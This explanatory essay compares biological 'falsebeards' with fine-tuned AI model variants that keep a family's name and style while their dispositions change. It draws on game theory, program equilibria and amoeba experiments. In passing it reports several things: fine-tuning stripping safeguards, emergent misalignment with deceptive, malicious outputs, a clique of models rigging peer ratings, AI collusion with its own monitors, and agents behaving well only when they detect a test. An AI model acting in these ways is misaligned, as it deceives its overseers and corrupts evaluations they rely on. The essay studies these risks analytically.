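# Falsebeards among AI models: when a fine-tuned variant keeps its markers but changes its dispositions

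## What a falsebeard is, in biology and among AI models

In evolutionary biology, a falsebeard is an individual that carries the marker of a cooperative type but does not cooperate. Its neighbours help it because of the marker and get nothing in return. The word comes from "green beard", biologists' name for a gene that gives its carriers a visible marker and makes them help others who have the marker.

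An AI model can end up in a similar position. Developers often take an existing model, train it a little further and release the result, which tends to keep the original's name, writing style and many of its measurable traits. If the extra training also makes the new version more likely to deceive the people and programs it deals with, anyone who judges it by its name or style will misjudge it. A marker here is anything observable that others use to decide what kind of partner they face. A disposition is what an individual or a model tends to do across situations, including whether it cooperates, refuses or deceives.

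### Hamilton's thought experiment

Altruism was a puzzle for the theory of natural selection, because a gene that makes an animal give up food or safety for a neighbour reduces that animal's number of offspring and so ought to die out. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, gave the general answer that the neighbour may carry a copy of the same gene, so helping the neighbour can spread it. Selection favours helping when rB > C, where C is the reproductive success the helper loses, B is the reproductive success the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, a measure of how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the gene. Full siblings have an r of one half, so selection favours helping a sibling only if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses.

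The recipients of help are usually relatives. But the condition depends only on the gene that causes the help, and Hamilton saw that unrelated individuals could also meet it if carriers of the gene could recognize one another. He imagined a "supergene", a cluster of genes that offspring inherit as one unit, that would affect a perceptible feature of the organism, the perception of that feature in others, and the social response to it. He conceded that this might sound improbable, but pointed out that the same objections would apply to assortative mating (the pairing of like with like), which has evidently evolved many times.

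Richard Dawkins coined the name "green beard" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where he imagined a gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them kind to anyone else with one. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) gives what has become the usual definition. A green beard is a gene, or a set of closely linked genes, that causes its carriers to display a label, recognise it in others, and behave altruistically toward those who display it. Closely linked genes lie so near each other on a chromosome that offspring almost always inherit them together.

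The greenbeard effect depends on the beard and the altruism staying together. If they separate, Gardner explains in *The greenbeard effect*, some individuals have the beard without the altruism. These falsebeards receive help but give none, so they do better than the true green beards around them. They can arise through mutation, through recombination (the reshuffling of chromosome segments in sexual reproduction), or through a gene elsewhere in the genome that switches off the helping but leaves the beard. In *Greenbeards*, Gardner and West (2009) calculate that such a gene has the advantage whether it is rare or common. Evidence of falsebeards in nature is scarce, although *Going against the family* describes one among social amoebae that lack a particular signalling gene.

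### Green beards and kin recognition

A marker can also be informative because its bearers come from the same family. An animal might be kind to neighbours that share its smell. Dawkins called this the armpit effect, though the usual term is kin recognition. The smell and the kindness can come from unrelated genes, even on different chromosomes. A shared smell is evidence of a recent common ancestor, which makes two animals alike across the whole genome, including the genes that govern their social behaviour.

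Gardner and West complain that writers on cooperation keep confusing the two mechanisms, and the difference matters for cheating. Two strangers with green beards are certain to share the beard gene and its close neighbours on the chromosome, but the rest of their genes are no more alike than those of any other two strangers. Once the helping gene separates from the beard gene, the beard no longer indicates whether its bearer will help. Two siblings who recognise each other by smell have inherited about half of all their genes in common, so the inference from smell to behaviour does not depend on a single genetic link.

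Kin recognition can fail when carriers of one marker do well. The marker spreads, and once nearly everyone has it, it no longer distinguishes family from strangers. *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation*, a 2011 paper on cooperation between bearers of the same tag, notes that this loss of diversity allows individuals to emerge who share the tag but do not cooperate.

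Clones are the extreme case of kinship, and the closest to copies of a computer file. Hamilton took relatedness within a clone to be 1, falling only as mutations accumulate. With one mutation per 100,000 generations at a given gene, he estimated that a clone's members would need nearly 40,000 generations to become as loosely related as full siblings. For a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes, that is about a year and a half. But he added that a new mutant is unrelated to the others at the gene that has just changed. A selfish mutation therefore gains at once, however well the rest of the genome still matches, so clone-mates can be almost identical and still differ in the trait that determines whether they can be trusted.

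### How people make variants of a model

A language model consists of a fixed series of arithmetic operations and a long list of numbers, called weights, that those operations use. The model converts text into numbers, multiplies them by successive tables of weights, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by comparing the model's predictions with real text, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this many times. No separate part of the weights holds the model's style, its knowledge or its habit of refusing certain requests. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy the model exactly.

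Some developers keep a model's weights private and sell access over the internet. Others release the weights openly. OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* describes an open-weight release as making the trained parameters available for download, so that others can run the model on their own machines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, stresses that a developer cannot recall the weights after release and that users can bypass the model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it.

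Fine-tuning takes the finished weights of an existing model, the parent, and trains them further on a new and usually much smaller set of examples. The resulting model is a variant, and the line of descent from a parent through its variants is a lineage.

A low-rank adapter does the same thing by training fewer numbers. The developer freezes the parent's weights and trains a small add-on. For example, a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 consists of two thin tables, B with 8 columns and A with 8 rows, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. Multiplying B by A gives a table the same size as W, and the variant uses W + BA where the parent used W.

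Editing dispenses with most of the training. Somebody works out which weights to alter in order to change a particular fact or behaviour, and alters them directly. The simplest edit adds to W a table built from two lists of numbers, u and v, and its effect on an input x is easy to write down:

(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + u(v·x)

The quantity v·x measures how far the input points in the direction v. When it is zero, this table's output is the same as before. The rank-8 adapter works the same way, leaving the output unchanged for at least 4,088 of the 4,096 independent directions an input can have. This is the main reason a small change to the weights can leave most of a model as it was. Real inputs seldom lie entirely within the unchanged directions, and later tables can amplify a small difference, so the algebra shows what is possible but guarantees little about a given case. Fine-tuning all the weights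 lacks this protection, but it starts from the parent's weights and usually stops soon, so habits that the new examples do not touch often persist.

The size of a change to a model's weights is a poor guide to how much its behavior will change. *"Emergent Misalignment" in LLMs* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. On prompts unrelated to code, the models then sometimes gave malicious advice and acted deceptively, though at other times they behaved as before.

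Variants are very common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. One model in IBM's Granite series had 18 direct offspring: five fine-tunes and 13 quantizations (copies with the weights stored at lower precision). The family had grown to 147 models over later generations. Developers also merge models by combining the weights of two or more parents.

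### When a variant is a falsebeard

A marker of lineage works mostly like kin recognition. A family name, a turn of phrase or a fingerprint (a measurement of weights or outputs that identifies a model or its lineage) is evidence of common descent, from which an observer infers that the variant resembles its parent in general, including in conduct. This inference doesn't require the same weights to produce both the writing style and cooperation. It is safest for an exact copy run in the same way. With a variant, somebody may have changed the trait the observer cares about, a problem Hamilton noticed in clones.

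The trees drawn by Laufer and colleagues give this picture some support. Models from one family resembled each other more than random pairs did. However, the researchers compared metadata, the short record that accompanies each model and lists such things as its licence, languages and task. This is evidence that markers run in families, but it doesn't show whether dispositions do. The researchers also found that two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which they attribute to fast changes in a consistent direction. Part of this difference could arise because a fine-tune's record can include a tag naming its parent, which siblings would share and the parent would lack.

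A green beard in the strict sense would need the marker and the help to come from one source. *EigenBench* (2025), a method for comparing models' values in which models judge one another's responses blind, includes something close to this. To test how easily a clique could rig the scores, its developers instructed some participants both to include a secret word in their responses and to prefer any response that contained it. They began with three ordinary personas and added up to five of these "greenbeards". The greenbeards' scores rose quickly as their number grew, while the scores of the original three hardly changed. A participant that used the secret word but judged without favour would have been a falsebeard in that group, because it would have benefited from the greenbeards' preference without returning it.

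Whether a variant is a falsebeard depends on what somebody took the marker to indicate. For example, a company might fine-tune an open-weight model to draft contracts in Portuguese, and an online marketplace might admit the variant because models of that lineage refuse to write fraudulent messages. The variant is a falsebeard for the marketplace if the training has removed those refusals, but not if they remain, however much else has changed. Either way, it is not a falsebeard for a customer who chose it because models of that lineage write good Portuguese. The company need not know that the refusals are gone, just as an amoeba can be a falsebeard without intending to deceive.

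An unrelated model that somebody uploads under a famous name also fits the biological definition, but that is plain impersonation, and comparing its weights with the real parent's would expose it. The fine-tuned variant is a harder case because it does belong to the family it is named after.

The word "falsebeard" seems to be used only in biology. AI researchers study parts of the idea under other names. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) is about similarity and draws on the green-beard literature, including work on amoebae and yeast. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tests how language models decide when they receive "similarity signals" about other agents, and reports drastic differences between models. Researchers call the change in a model's behavior after training on insecure code "emergent misalignment".

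### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

| | In living organisms | Among AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | A visible trait, a smell, a protein on the cell surface | A name, a writing style, a fingerprint, a credential |
| Recognition | Perceiving the trait in another individual | Reading the name or credential, or measuring the fingerprint |
| Help | An act that costs the helper offspring and benefits the recipient | Cooperating in a shared task, granting access, giving a good rating |
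| Mutation | A random change in DNA | Fine-tuning, an adapter, an edit or a merge |
| Reproduction | Offspring inherit the parent's genes | People copy the weights and run them |

The row on mutation is the weakest, because genetic mutations arise without regard to their usefulness, whereas people make variants on purpose. Even licence changes show a direction. Laufer and colleagues found a changed licence in about 15 per cent of some 320,000 parent-child pairs, and 84 per cent of those changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive terms toward permissive ones. About half would have fitted if the changes were undirected. Someone who wants a variant that keeps the family's good reputation but lacks its scruples can make one deliberately.

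Amoebae and models also reproduce differently. A falsebeard amoeba multiplies because cheating leaves it with more offspring, whereas a model multiplies when people choose to download or deploy it. A model's cheating of its partners may attract those people, repel them or escape their notice. The biological result that falsebeards spread therefore applies to models only where the people who choose them benefit from the cheating.

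Animals and AI models differ most in what determines their behaviour. An animal's surroundings affect how it behaves, but instructions can change a model's behaviour from one minute to the next. Whoever deploys a model usually gives it a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation, which might tell one copy to bargain fairly and another to win by any means. A model with access to a payment system can also do harm that the same model in a chat window cannot. Instructions alone produced the greenbeards in *EigenBench*. Two copies with identical weights will pass any test of lineage based on those weights, even though one of them may behave like a falsebeard.

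## When it pays to trust a marker

Natural selection can favour an animal that helps anyone with the right marker, and an agent that thinks about its choices can have good reason to do the same. In the standard evolutionary model, falsebeards start to spread as soon as the first one appears. But a reasoning agent can still benefit from trusting the marker until there are a good many of them.

### How falsebeards spread

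Suppose everyone in a large population has the marker. True bearers help any partner who has it, and falsebeards help nobody. Each individual meets one partner at random. Everyone has a baseline of one offspring, and helping subtracts c from the helper's total and adds b to the partner's. Let q be the share of falsebeards.

The chance of meeting a true bearer is 1 − q, so both types receive b(1 − q) on average. True bearers also pay c at every meeting, because every partner has the marker. The expected numbers of offspring are therefore:

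True bearer: 1 + b(1 − q) − c

Falsebeard: 1 + b(1 − q)

The falsebeard is ahead by c at every value of q. If offspring take after their parent, the share of falsebeards in the next generation is q times the falsebeard's number of offspring, divided by the population average of 1 + (b − c)(1 − q).

With b = 3 and c = 1, this gives a new share of q(4 − 3q)/(3 − 2q). If falsebeards start at 1 per cent, they have 3.97 offspring each and true bearers have 2.97, so after one generation the falsebeards' share is 0.01 × 3.97/2.98, or 1.33 per cent. It rises to 1.77 per cent in the second generation and 2.36 per cent in the third.

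| Generation | Share of falsebeards | Offspring per true bearer | Offspring per falsebeard | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.97 | 3.97 | 2.98 |
| 5 | 4.2% | 2.87 | 3.87 | 2.92 |
| 10 | 17.0% | 2.49 | 3.49 | 2.66 |
| 15 | 60.3% | 1.19 | 2.19 | 1.79 |
| 18 | 95.6% | 0.13 | 1.13 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 99.99% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The spread accelerates because falsebeards keep having one more offspring each than true bearers while both totals shrink. At the start a falsebeard has a third more offspring than a true bearer, and by generation 15 it has nearly twice as many. Eventually each member of the population has one offspring, as if nobody had ever helped. Falsebeards then have far fewer offspring than the first ones did, but none of them would gain by starting to help. Smaller stakes only slow the spread. With b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, falsebeards take about 55 generations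 to become the majority instead of 15.

These calculations use Gardner and West's random-pairing model and agree with their result for a gene elsewhere in the genome that switches off helping. A mutation in the greenbeard gene itself that kept the marker but stopped the helping would have the same advantage.

The greenbeard gene can spread because its carriers help only each other. If a share p of the population has the gene and there are no falsebeards yet, a carrier gains p(b − c) more than an individual without a beard. This advantage is positive whenever b exceeds c, however rare the gene is, so the gene can spread until everyone has the beard and it no longer excludes anyone.

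If the model again includes beardless individuals, with a share p of the population having beards and a share q of those beards being false, a true bearer's advantage over a beardless individual is p[(1 − q)b − c]. The marker is worth acting on as long as this is positive, which means q must be below 1 − c/b, or two-thirds in the example. Below that threshold, true green beards do better than beardless individuals, even though they lose ground to falsebeards from the first generation.

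### Playing against a copy of oneself

An amoeba's genes determine whether it helps, but an agent that can reason might ask whether helping a particular partner is a good idea. Economists study this choice with the donation game, in which two players each decide, once and simultaneously, whether to give up c so that the other receives b. With b = 3 and c = 1, each player gets 2 if both help and 0 if both refuse. If only one helps, that player loses 1 and the other gains 3. The game is a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Refusing saves a player c whatever the partner does, so standard game theory predicts that both will refuse.

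Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that players who know they reason alike should help each other, and called this superrationality. If two players think the same way about the same problem, they will reach the same conclusion, so the only choice is between both helping, for 2 each, and both refusing, for 0 each.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is sound. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that an agent would be most pleased to learn it had chosen, given everything the choice is evidence for. Helping is evidence that a copy is helping too, so the theory recommends helping. Causal decision theory counts only what the act brings about. The agent's decision doesn't change what the copy chooses, so this theory recommends refusing and saving c.

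The dispute is the same as the one over Newcomb's problem, as Steven Brams and David Lewis pointed out in the 1970s. A player can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Causal theorists take both boxes because their choice can't change what is already in the closed one, while evidential theorists take only the closed box because the people who do so are the ones who find the million. A near-copy in the donation game is like the predictor, because its choice correlates with the player's without causally depending on it.

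Evidential theorists can point out that pairs of copies who reason causally get nothing, while pairs who reason evidentially get 2 each. Causal theorists reply that each member of the second pair would have got 3 by refusing, and was lucky to have a partner who reasons evidentially. A third view, functional decision theory, treats the two copies as running one computation, so each copy decides for both.

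The mathematics does not settle whether an agent should give weight to the correlation. The conditions in the next two parts apply only to agents that do, and a strictly causal reasoner will refuse to cooperate however similar its partner is. Language models are divided in much the same way, and some refuse even when the partner is described as 100 per cent similar.

### How similar a partner has to be

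Superrationality covers exact copies. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, by Akash Kundu, Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues, extends the idea to partners that are only partly alike. The extended version uses one number, s, the probability that a partner changes its choice in the same way as oneself.

Suppose both players follow a strategy x and one of them considers switching to y. The usual test for an equilibrium, due to John Nash, assumes that the partner stays at x. In a similarity equilibrium, the partner also switches to y with probability s, and otherwise stays at x. The pair is stable if no switch pays on that assumption:

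u(x, x) ≥ s·u(y, y) + (1 − s)·u(y, x) for every y

Here u(y, x) is the payoff to a player who plays y against a partner who plays x. At s = 0 this is Nash's test. At s = 1 it compares only the outcomes in which both players do the same thing, which is Hofstadter's argument.

In the donation game, two players who both help get b − c each. If one considers refusing, there is a probability s that the partner refuses too, which leaves nothing, and a probability 1 − s that the partner still helps, which gives b. Mutual help is therefore stable if

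b − c ≥ (1 − s)b, which simplifies to s·b ≥ c.

Refusing only occasionally doesn't avoid this, because refusing with a small probability ε changes the payoff by ε(c − s·b), which has the same sign as the change from always refusing. If both players refuse, a player who switches to helping expects to gain s·b − c, so mutual refusal breaks down when s·b is greater than c. So there is a single threshold, s = c/b, which is one third in the example.

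The condition has the form of Hamilton's rule, rB > C, with similarity in place of relatedness, but the benefit goes to a different party. In Hamilton's rule, the helper gets nothing back, and B counts because the recipient carries the same gene. The agent in the donation game cares only about its own payoff, and helps because its helping is evidence that it will receive help. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, describes a case in which one individual can give another a resource that is worth more to the recipient, who cannot give anything in return. A shared green-beard gene favours the gift, but similarity gives a self-interested agent no reason to make it.

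In the formula, s should measure how much a model's helping raises its chance of receiving help. How often two models give the same answer is a poor measure of this, because two models that refuse everyone always agree, yet neither would start helping because the other did. Two models that choose by coin flip agree half the time, although their choices are unrelated. Suppose "90 per cent similar" means only that the partner makes the same choice as oneself 90 per cent of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Then helping raises the chance of receiving help from 10 to 90 per cent, so s is 0.8. With 60 per cent agreement, s would be 0.2, and trust would not be worthwhile in the example.

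An agent might also work out the connection for itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes idealised learners that are uncertain about their own future actions and predict them along with everything else. Such a learner forms a single set of beliefs about itself and others running similar algorithms, so an action it is considering can change what it expects them to do. These learners cooperate in ways that agents cannot if they treat themselves as separate from their surroundings.

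### When some marked partners are falsebeards

The similarity equilibrium takes s as known. An agent that relies on a marker may know how similar it is to the parent model, but some models with that marker may have changed from the parent. The extension below is the author's own derivation and does not appear in the papers discussed here.

Suppose a share q of marked partners are decoupled, so that their choices no longer go with one's own, and the marker is all one can see. An unaltered partner follows a change of choice with probability s and a decoupled one never does, so for a randomly met partner the probability is (1 − q)s. Helping then changes one's expected payoff by (1 − q)·s·b − c, and trust pays if

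(1 − q)·s·b ≥ c, or equivalently q ≤ 1 − c/(s·b).

With b = 3, c = 1 and s = 0.9, the limit is 1 − 1/2.7, or about 0.63, so it can make sense to trust a marker even when more than half its bearers are false. For exact copies, with s = 1, the limit is 1 − c/b. Above that same limit, true green beards do worse than beardless animals.

| Similarity s | Limit on q when b is 1.5 times c | When b is 3 times c | When b is 10 times c |
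|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | trust never pays | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | trust never pays | 0.17 | 0.75 |

Trusting a marker becomes much less valuable well before the limit. In the main example, the expected gain from helping falls from 1.7 with no falsebeards to 0.35 when half of all marked partners are falsebeards.

The limit is also generous because a falsebeard in the donation game can do nothing worse than keep what it receives. Trusting an AI agent often means giving it access to something, such as files or a payment account. If a falsebeard uses that access to do extra damage h, the condition becomes (1 − q)·s·b ≥ c + q·h. With the other numbers as before, the limit drops from 0.63 to 0.22 when h is 5, and to below 0.02 when h is 100.

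A similar rule applies to groups. In a public goods game, each of n players decides whether to put one unit into a pool, which is multiplied by a factor α and shared equally. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* lets similarity differ between pairs of players, and contributing is then worthwhile for a player if their similarities to all the others add up to at least n/α − 1. With five players and α = 2, the sum must reach 1.5. Four partners with similarity 0.9 give 3.6. Contributing is still worthwhile if two of them are decoupled, which lowers the sum to 1.8, but not if three are, which lowers it to 0.9.

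All this assumes that s was estimated from unaltered partners. If an agent instead estimated s from a random sample of marked partners, the estimate already accounts for falsebeards, and the agent should not discount for them again.

### Programs that read each other

People who deploy agents can avoid the dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists. Suppose two of them each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. Each person's choice of program then causally affects what the other program does. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs where no player could get a better payoff by changing only their own.

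Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the idea in 2004, gave a very short program that achieves cooperation. It cooperates if the other program is identical to it, character for character, and defects otherwise. In the usual version of the game, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both submit Tennenholtz's program, each gets 3. If one player submits a different program instead, Tennenholtz's program defects and that player gets at most 1.

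A falsebeard can't pass this test, because the marker is the entire program, but a program that differs only by an extra comment in its code would fail too. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call equilibria that rely on such a test "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. For language models, the comparison would also have to include the numerical precision of the weights, the surrounding software and the prompt, since all of these can affect what the agent does. Few agents that meet in practice would match on all of them.

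Other programs respond to what the partner does instead of how its code is written. The ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its partner's program and copies the action. When two of these meet, each runs the other, which runs the first again, until one of them cooperates unconditionally. Each earlier run then copies that cooperation, so the original two cooperate as well. A different kind of Fair Bot cooperates if it can find a proof that its partner will. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the two kinds also cooperate with each other, although their code has little in common.

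Most AI agents know far less about each other than these programs do, and may know only that they belong to the same model family. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each program a set of probabilities over the programs it might be facing, instead of its opponent's code. One of the paper's programs cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with is at least α, its level of caution. If it would cooperate with all the true members of a family and none of the falsebeards, it trusts the family when 1 − q is at least α.

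They also prove a theorem that describes the falsebeard problem almost exactly. If each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player prefers, then the only stable outcomes in which players do not randomise are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

This is compatible with the finding that trust can survive a q of 0.63, because that threshold takes q as given, while in the theorem q depends on what the players choose. A program that looks cooperative and defects always does better for its owner, so every player chooses one and q goes to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues get the same result when players submit an arbitrary tag from 1 to 100 along with a policy for responding to the other's tag. Both players defect in every Nash equilibrium, because nothing ties the tag to the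 policy. A marker can support trust among agents whose makers did not set out to exploit it, but it gives no protection against makers who can copy it freely and have something to gain.

Cooperation of this kind is not always welcome. Duclaux and colleagues mainly worry about collusion, for example between an AI system and another meant to report its misbehaviour. A falsebeard that kept the family marker but still reported its relatives would help the people who rely on those reports.

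### Similarity as a single number

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* explores a case between having full access to another player's code and knowing only its family name. Each player submits a policy, and each policy receives one number, a noisy measure of how different the two policies are. A simple policy cooperates if this number is at or below a threshold and defects otherwise.

In the paper's main example, the measure is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If one player picks a threshold of 1/2 and the other picks 3/4, the gap is 1/4. The first player then cooperates when the random amount is at most 1/4, which happens a quarter of the time, and the second cooperates when it is at most 1/2, which happens half the time. If both pick a threshold of 1, both always cooperate.

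That last pair is an equilibrium when b = 3 and c = 1. A player who lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.9 defects 20 per cent of the time, because the threshold is lower and the gap is also wider. The opponent sees the same gap and defects 10 per cent of the time. The first player therefore gains 0.2 by cooperating less but loses 0.3 because the opponent also cooperates less. Each defection brings half a defection in return, so the signal has the same effect as a similarity of one half, and cooperation is stable when b is at least twice c. This result doesn't require evidential reasoning, because the measured difference depends on the policies the players actually submit.

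The researchers then tried neural networks on a more complicated version of the game, in which full cooperation was worth −1 to each player and full defection −5. In 26 runs, the networks learned to respond to each other without special preparation, and none of these runs reached a cooperative result. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated opponents. Of these 28 runs, 26 settled into partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.8.

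This preparation may not protect a network against falsebeards. A network that has learned to tell copies from random opponents may not be able to tell a cooperative partner from a competent, trained one that defects, and it may keep cooperating with partners that are too different from it. The researchers list this among the method's limitations.

### Why closeness in weights can mislead

The result depends on what the number measures, which in the experiments was the average distance between the two networks' outputs over a sample of situations. Comparing weights can give the wrong answer about whether two models are alike, even in a very simple case, though it may look like a more direct test.

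A hypothetical model decides whether to help based on 10,000 inputs, each either +1 or −1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and helps if the total is positive. Each weight is about 0.1 in size, so the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) is about 10. In one situation the total is +5, so the model helps.

Now suppose someone lowers each weight by 0.001 where its input in that situation is +1, and raises it by 0.001 where the input is −1. Each change lowers the total by 0.001, so all 10,000 together lower it by 10, from 5 to −5, and the model refuses. But the weights have moved a distance of only 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, or 1 per cent of their length.

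In unrelated situations the shifts mostly cancel out, typically changing the total by about 0.1, when totals of around 10 in either direction are normal. So the model behaves almost exactly as before, including in the ways people use to recognise its family.

A harmless variant can easily be further from the parent than the one that refuses. Suppose a developer stores the weights less precisely, which moves each one up or down by 0.005 at random. The distance is now 0.5, five times as large, but the random movements typically change the total by only 0.5, too little to turn +5 into a refusal. An agent that trusted whichever variant had the closest weights would pick the one that refuses. Real networks consist of many such sums feeding into each other, and many small changes can add up there too if their effects are all in the same direction.

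Comparing outputs avoids this mistake, as long as the sample includes situations like the one that matters. A variant that reverses its conduct in one situation in a thousand will still look very similar on average. Duclaux and colleagues argue that tests deter nothing if an agent can distinguish them from the real interaction, because it can pass the test and then do as it likes.

### Models are not bred by natural selection

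A reader could fairly object that the 15 generations in the first table have no counterpart among AI models, because models multiply only when people choose to copy them.

For the reasoning agent, though, the cause of q doesn't matter, because only the level of q enters the condition (1 − q)·s·b ≥ c. And q can rise even if falsebeards have no advantage. Suppose that each month developers replace 5 per cent of a family's unaltered models with variants whose disposition has changed for reasons unrelated to cooperation, such as better results on legal documents. If q starts at 0.01, it passes 0.63 in the twentieth month. Biologists would call this mutation pressure. It is usually weak in animals because mutations at any one gene are rare. Among models, its strength depends on how often developers make variants, which is very often, and on how often the changes affect the disposition in question.

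People can also lower q by finding falsebeards and replacing them with sound copies. If they replace a share r of the falsebeards each month while a share m of the unaltered models become decoupled, q settles at m/(m + r). With m at 5 per cent, trust persists in the main example if r is at least about 3 per cent. This is also the author's own calculation, and the monthly rates are illustrative.

Selection can still make the problem worse. If a developer profits from a variant that accepts help but gives none, the incentive in Duclaux and colleagues' theorem applies, and q can rise much faster than it would by accident.

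The q in these formulas is the share of falsebeards among the partners an agent meets, which may be very different from their share of published models. If one of a family's ten variants is a falsebeard but handles 70 per cent of the traffic, q is 0.7 and trusting the family name is no longer worthwhile.

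## Falsebeards in living organisms and what limits them

In the random-pairing model, falsebeards take over whatever their starting share. Yet green beards have persisted in nature. One of the best-studied belongs to *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba that eats bacteria. Researchers have produced a falsebeard of this species in the laboratory, which let them measure what it gains from its partners and what it loses without them.

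### How the amoebae cooperate

When the bacteria run out, the amoebae stop dividing and gather into a slug of many cells. The slug crawls to a new place and turns into a fruiting body, a ball of spores on a thin stalk. About 80 per cent of the cells become spores, which can survive and found new populations. The other 20 per cent die to form the stalk, which lifts the spores up to a few millimetres above the soil.

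The stalk seems to help the spores travel. *Fruiting bodies of the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum increase spore transport* reports that fruit flies picked up spores more readily from intact fruiting bodies than from ones the researchers had knocked over. The difference was at least twofold at the earliest time points, which outweighs the loss of a fifth of the cells.

A cell that joins a slug and always becomes a spore gets the benefit of the stalk without the risk of dying in it. Two surface proteins limit which other cells it can exploit in this way. TgrC1 is the marker, and TgrB1 is the receptor on neighbouring cells that binds to it. Both vary greatly between strains, and they bind only if their types match. Cells of matching types develop together, while strongly mismatched strains mostly sort into separate fruiting bodies.

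Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, tested whether the receptor also controls altruism. They mixed ordinary cells with an equal number of mutants whose TgrB1 is active even when it has no marker to bind. The mutants collected in the parts of the slug that become stalk, and the ordinary cells made 24 per cent more spores than they did without the mutants. With a second activating mutation, the increase was 33 per cent. The mutants' own spore count did not fall measurably, which is surprising if they were sacrificing themselves. One explanation the researchers offer is that the mixed groups recruit cells that would otherwise have become neither spores nor stalk.

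Deleting the tgrB1 gene had the opposite effect. On their own, fewer than 3 per cent of the deletion mutants became spores, but mixing them with ordinary cells raised their spore count more than sevenfold and cut the ordinary cells' count by 24 per cent. The ordinary cells also built most of the stalk. In repeat tests with all four combinations of two marker types, the mutants gained only from partners with the same type of TgrC1. Cells that lacked both genes gained nothing.

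These mutants have the marker but do not help, so they seem to be falsebeards. *Going against the family* treats them as a doubtful case because a cell without the TgrB1 receptor also cannot recognise others. A clear falsebeard would keep both the marker and the receptor but not help.

### A mutant that keeps marker and receptor

The same laboratory got such a mutant by removing rapgapB, a gene that appears to act later in the chain of signals that starts at TgrB1. The evidence for its position is genetic, since removing rapgapB largely repairs the development of cells that lack tgrB1 or tgrC1. The researchers did not test whether the proteins physically interact.

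They gave ordinary cells a green fluorescent label and the mutants a red one, grew the two strains separately, and then starved groups of 5 million cells, some containing one strain and others an equal mix of both. They counted the spores after 40 hours and halved the counts from the unmixed groups to make them comparable. The mutants were almost absent from the stalk and plentiful among the spores, and swapping the colours made no difference.

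In the mix, the mutants made about 14 times as many spores as they did alone. To find out whether this depended on the marker, the researchers replaced the tgrB1 and tgrC1 genes of some cells with those of a wild strain, QS31. Mutants with the QS31 marker made almost 11 times as many spores with a QS31 partner as they did alone. When the partner had the original marker, the two strains formed almost completely separate structures and neither strain's spore count changed significantly. This is the best evidence that the mutant is a falsebeard, since a cell that exploited any neighbour, or that had lost its marker, would not show this pattern.

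It is less certain how much the mutant harms its partners. The fourteenfold rise mostly reflects how badly the mutant does alone. In the mix it made only 12 per cent more spores than the ordinary cells, a difference that could easily be chance with three repetitions, and the ordinary cells' count did not fall significantly. For unknown reasons, an older mutant, in which inserted DNA disrupts the same gene, was more aggressive. It made 35 per cent more spores than its partner, whose output fell 2.3-fold.

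### Why such cheaters may fail in the wild

Without ordinary cells around it, the rapgapB mutant mostly stalls as a clump with several tips. A few clumps go on to make small fruiting bodies with short, gnarled stalks. The spore counts allow a rough estimate of how often the mutant would need a partner. If an ordinary cell's output is 100, the mutant's is about 112 in an equal mix and 8 alone. When a share m of its groups are mixed, it averages

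112m + 8(1 − m),

which reaches 100 only when m is about 0.88. If the 12 per cent lead is due to chance, the mutant never breaks even. The older mutant does worse by this measure. It outproduces its partner, but it still makes only about 59 spores for every 100 that the same number of ordinary cells make in a group of their own, because the whole mixed group does badly. A rare mutant in a mostly ordinary group might do better than these equal mixes suggest.

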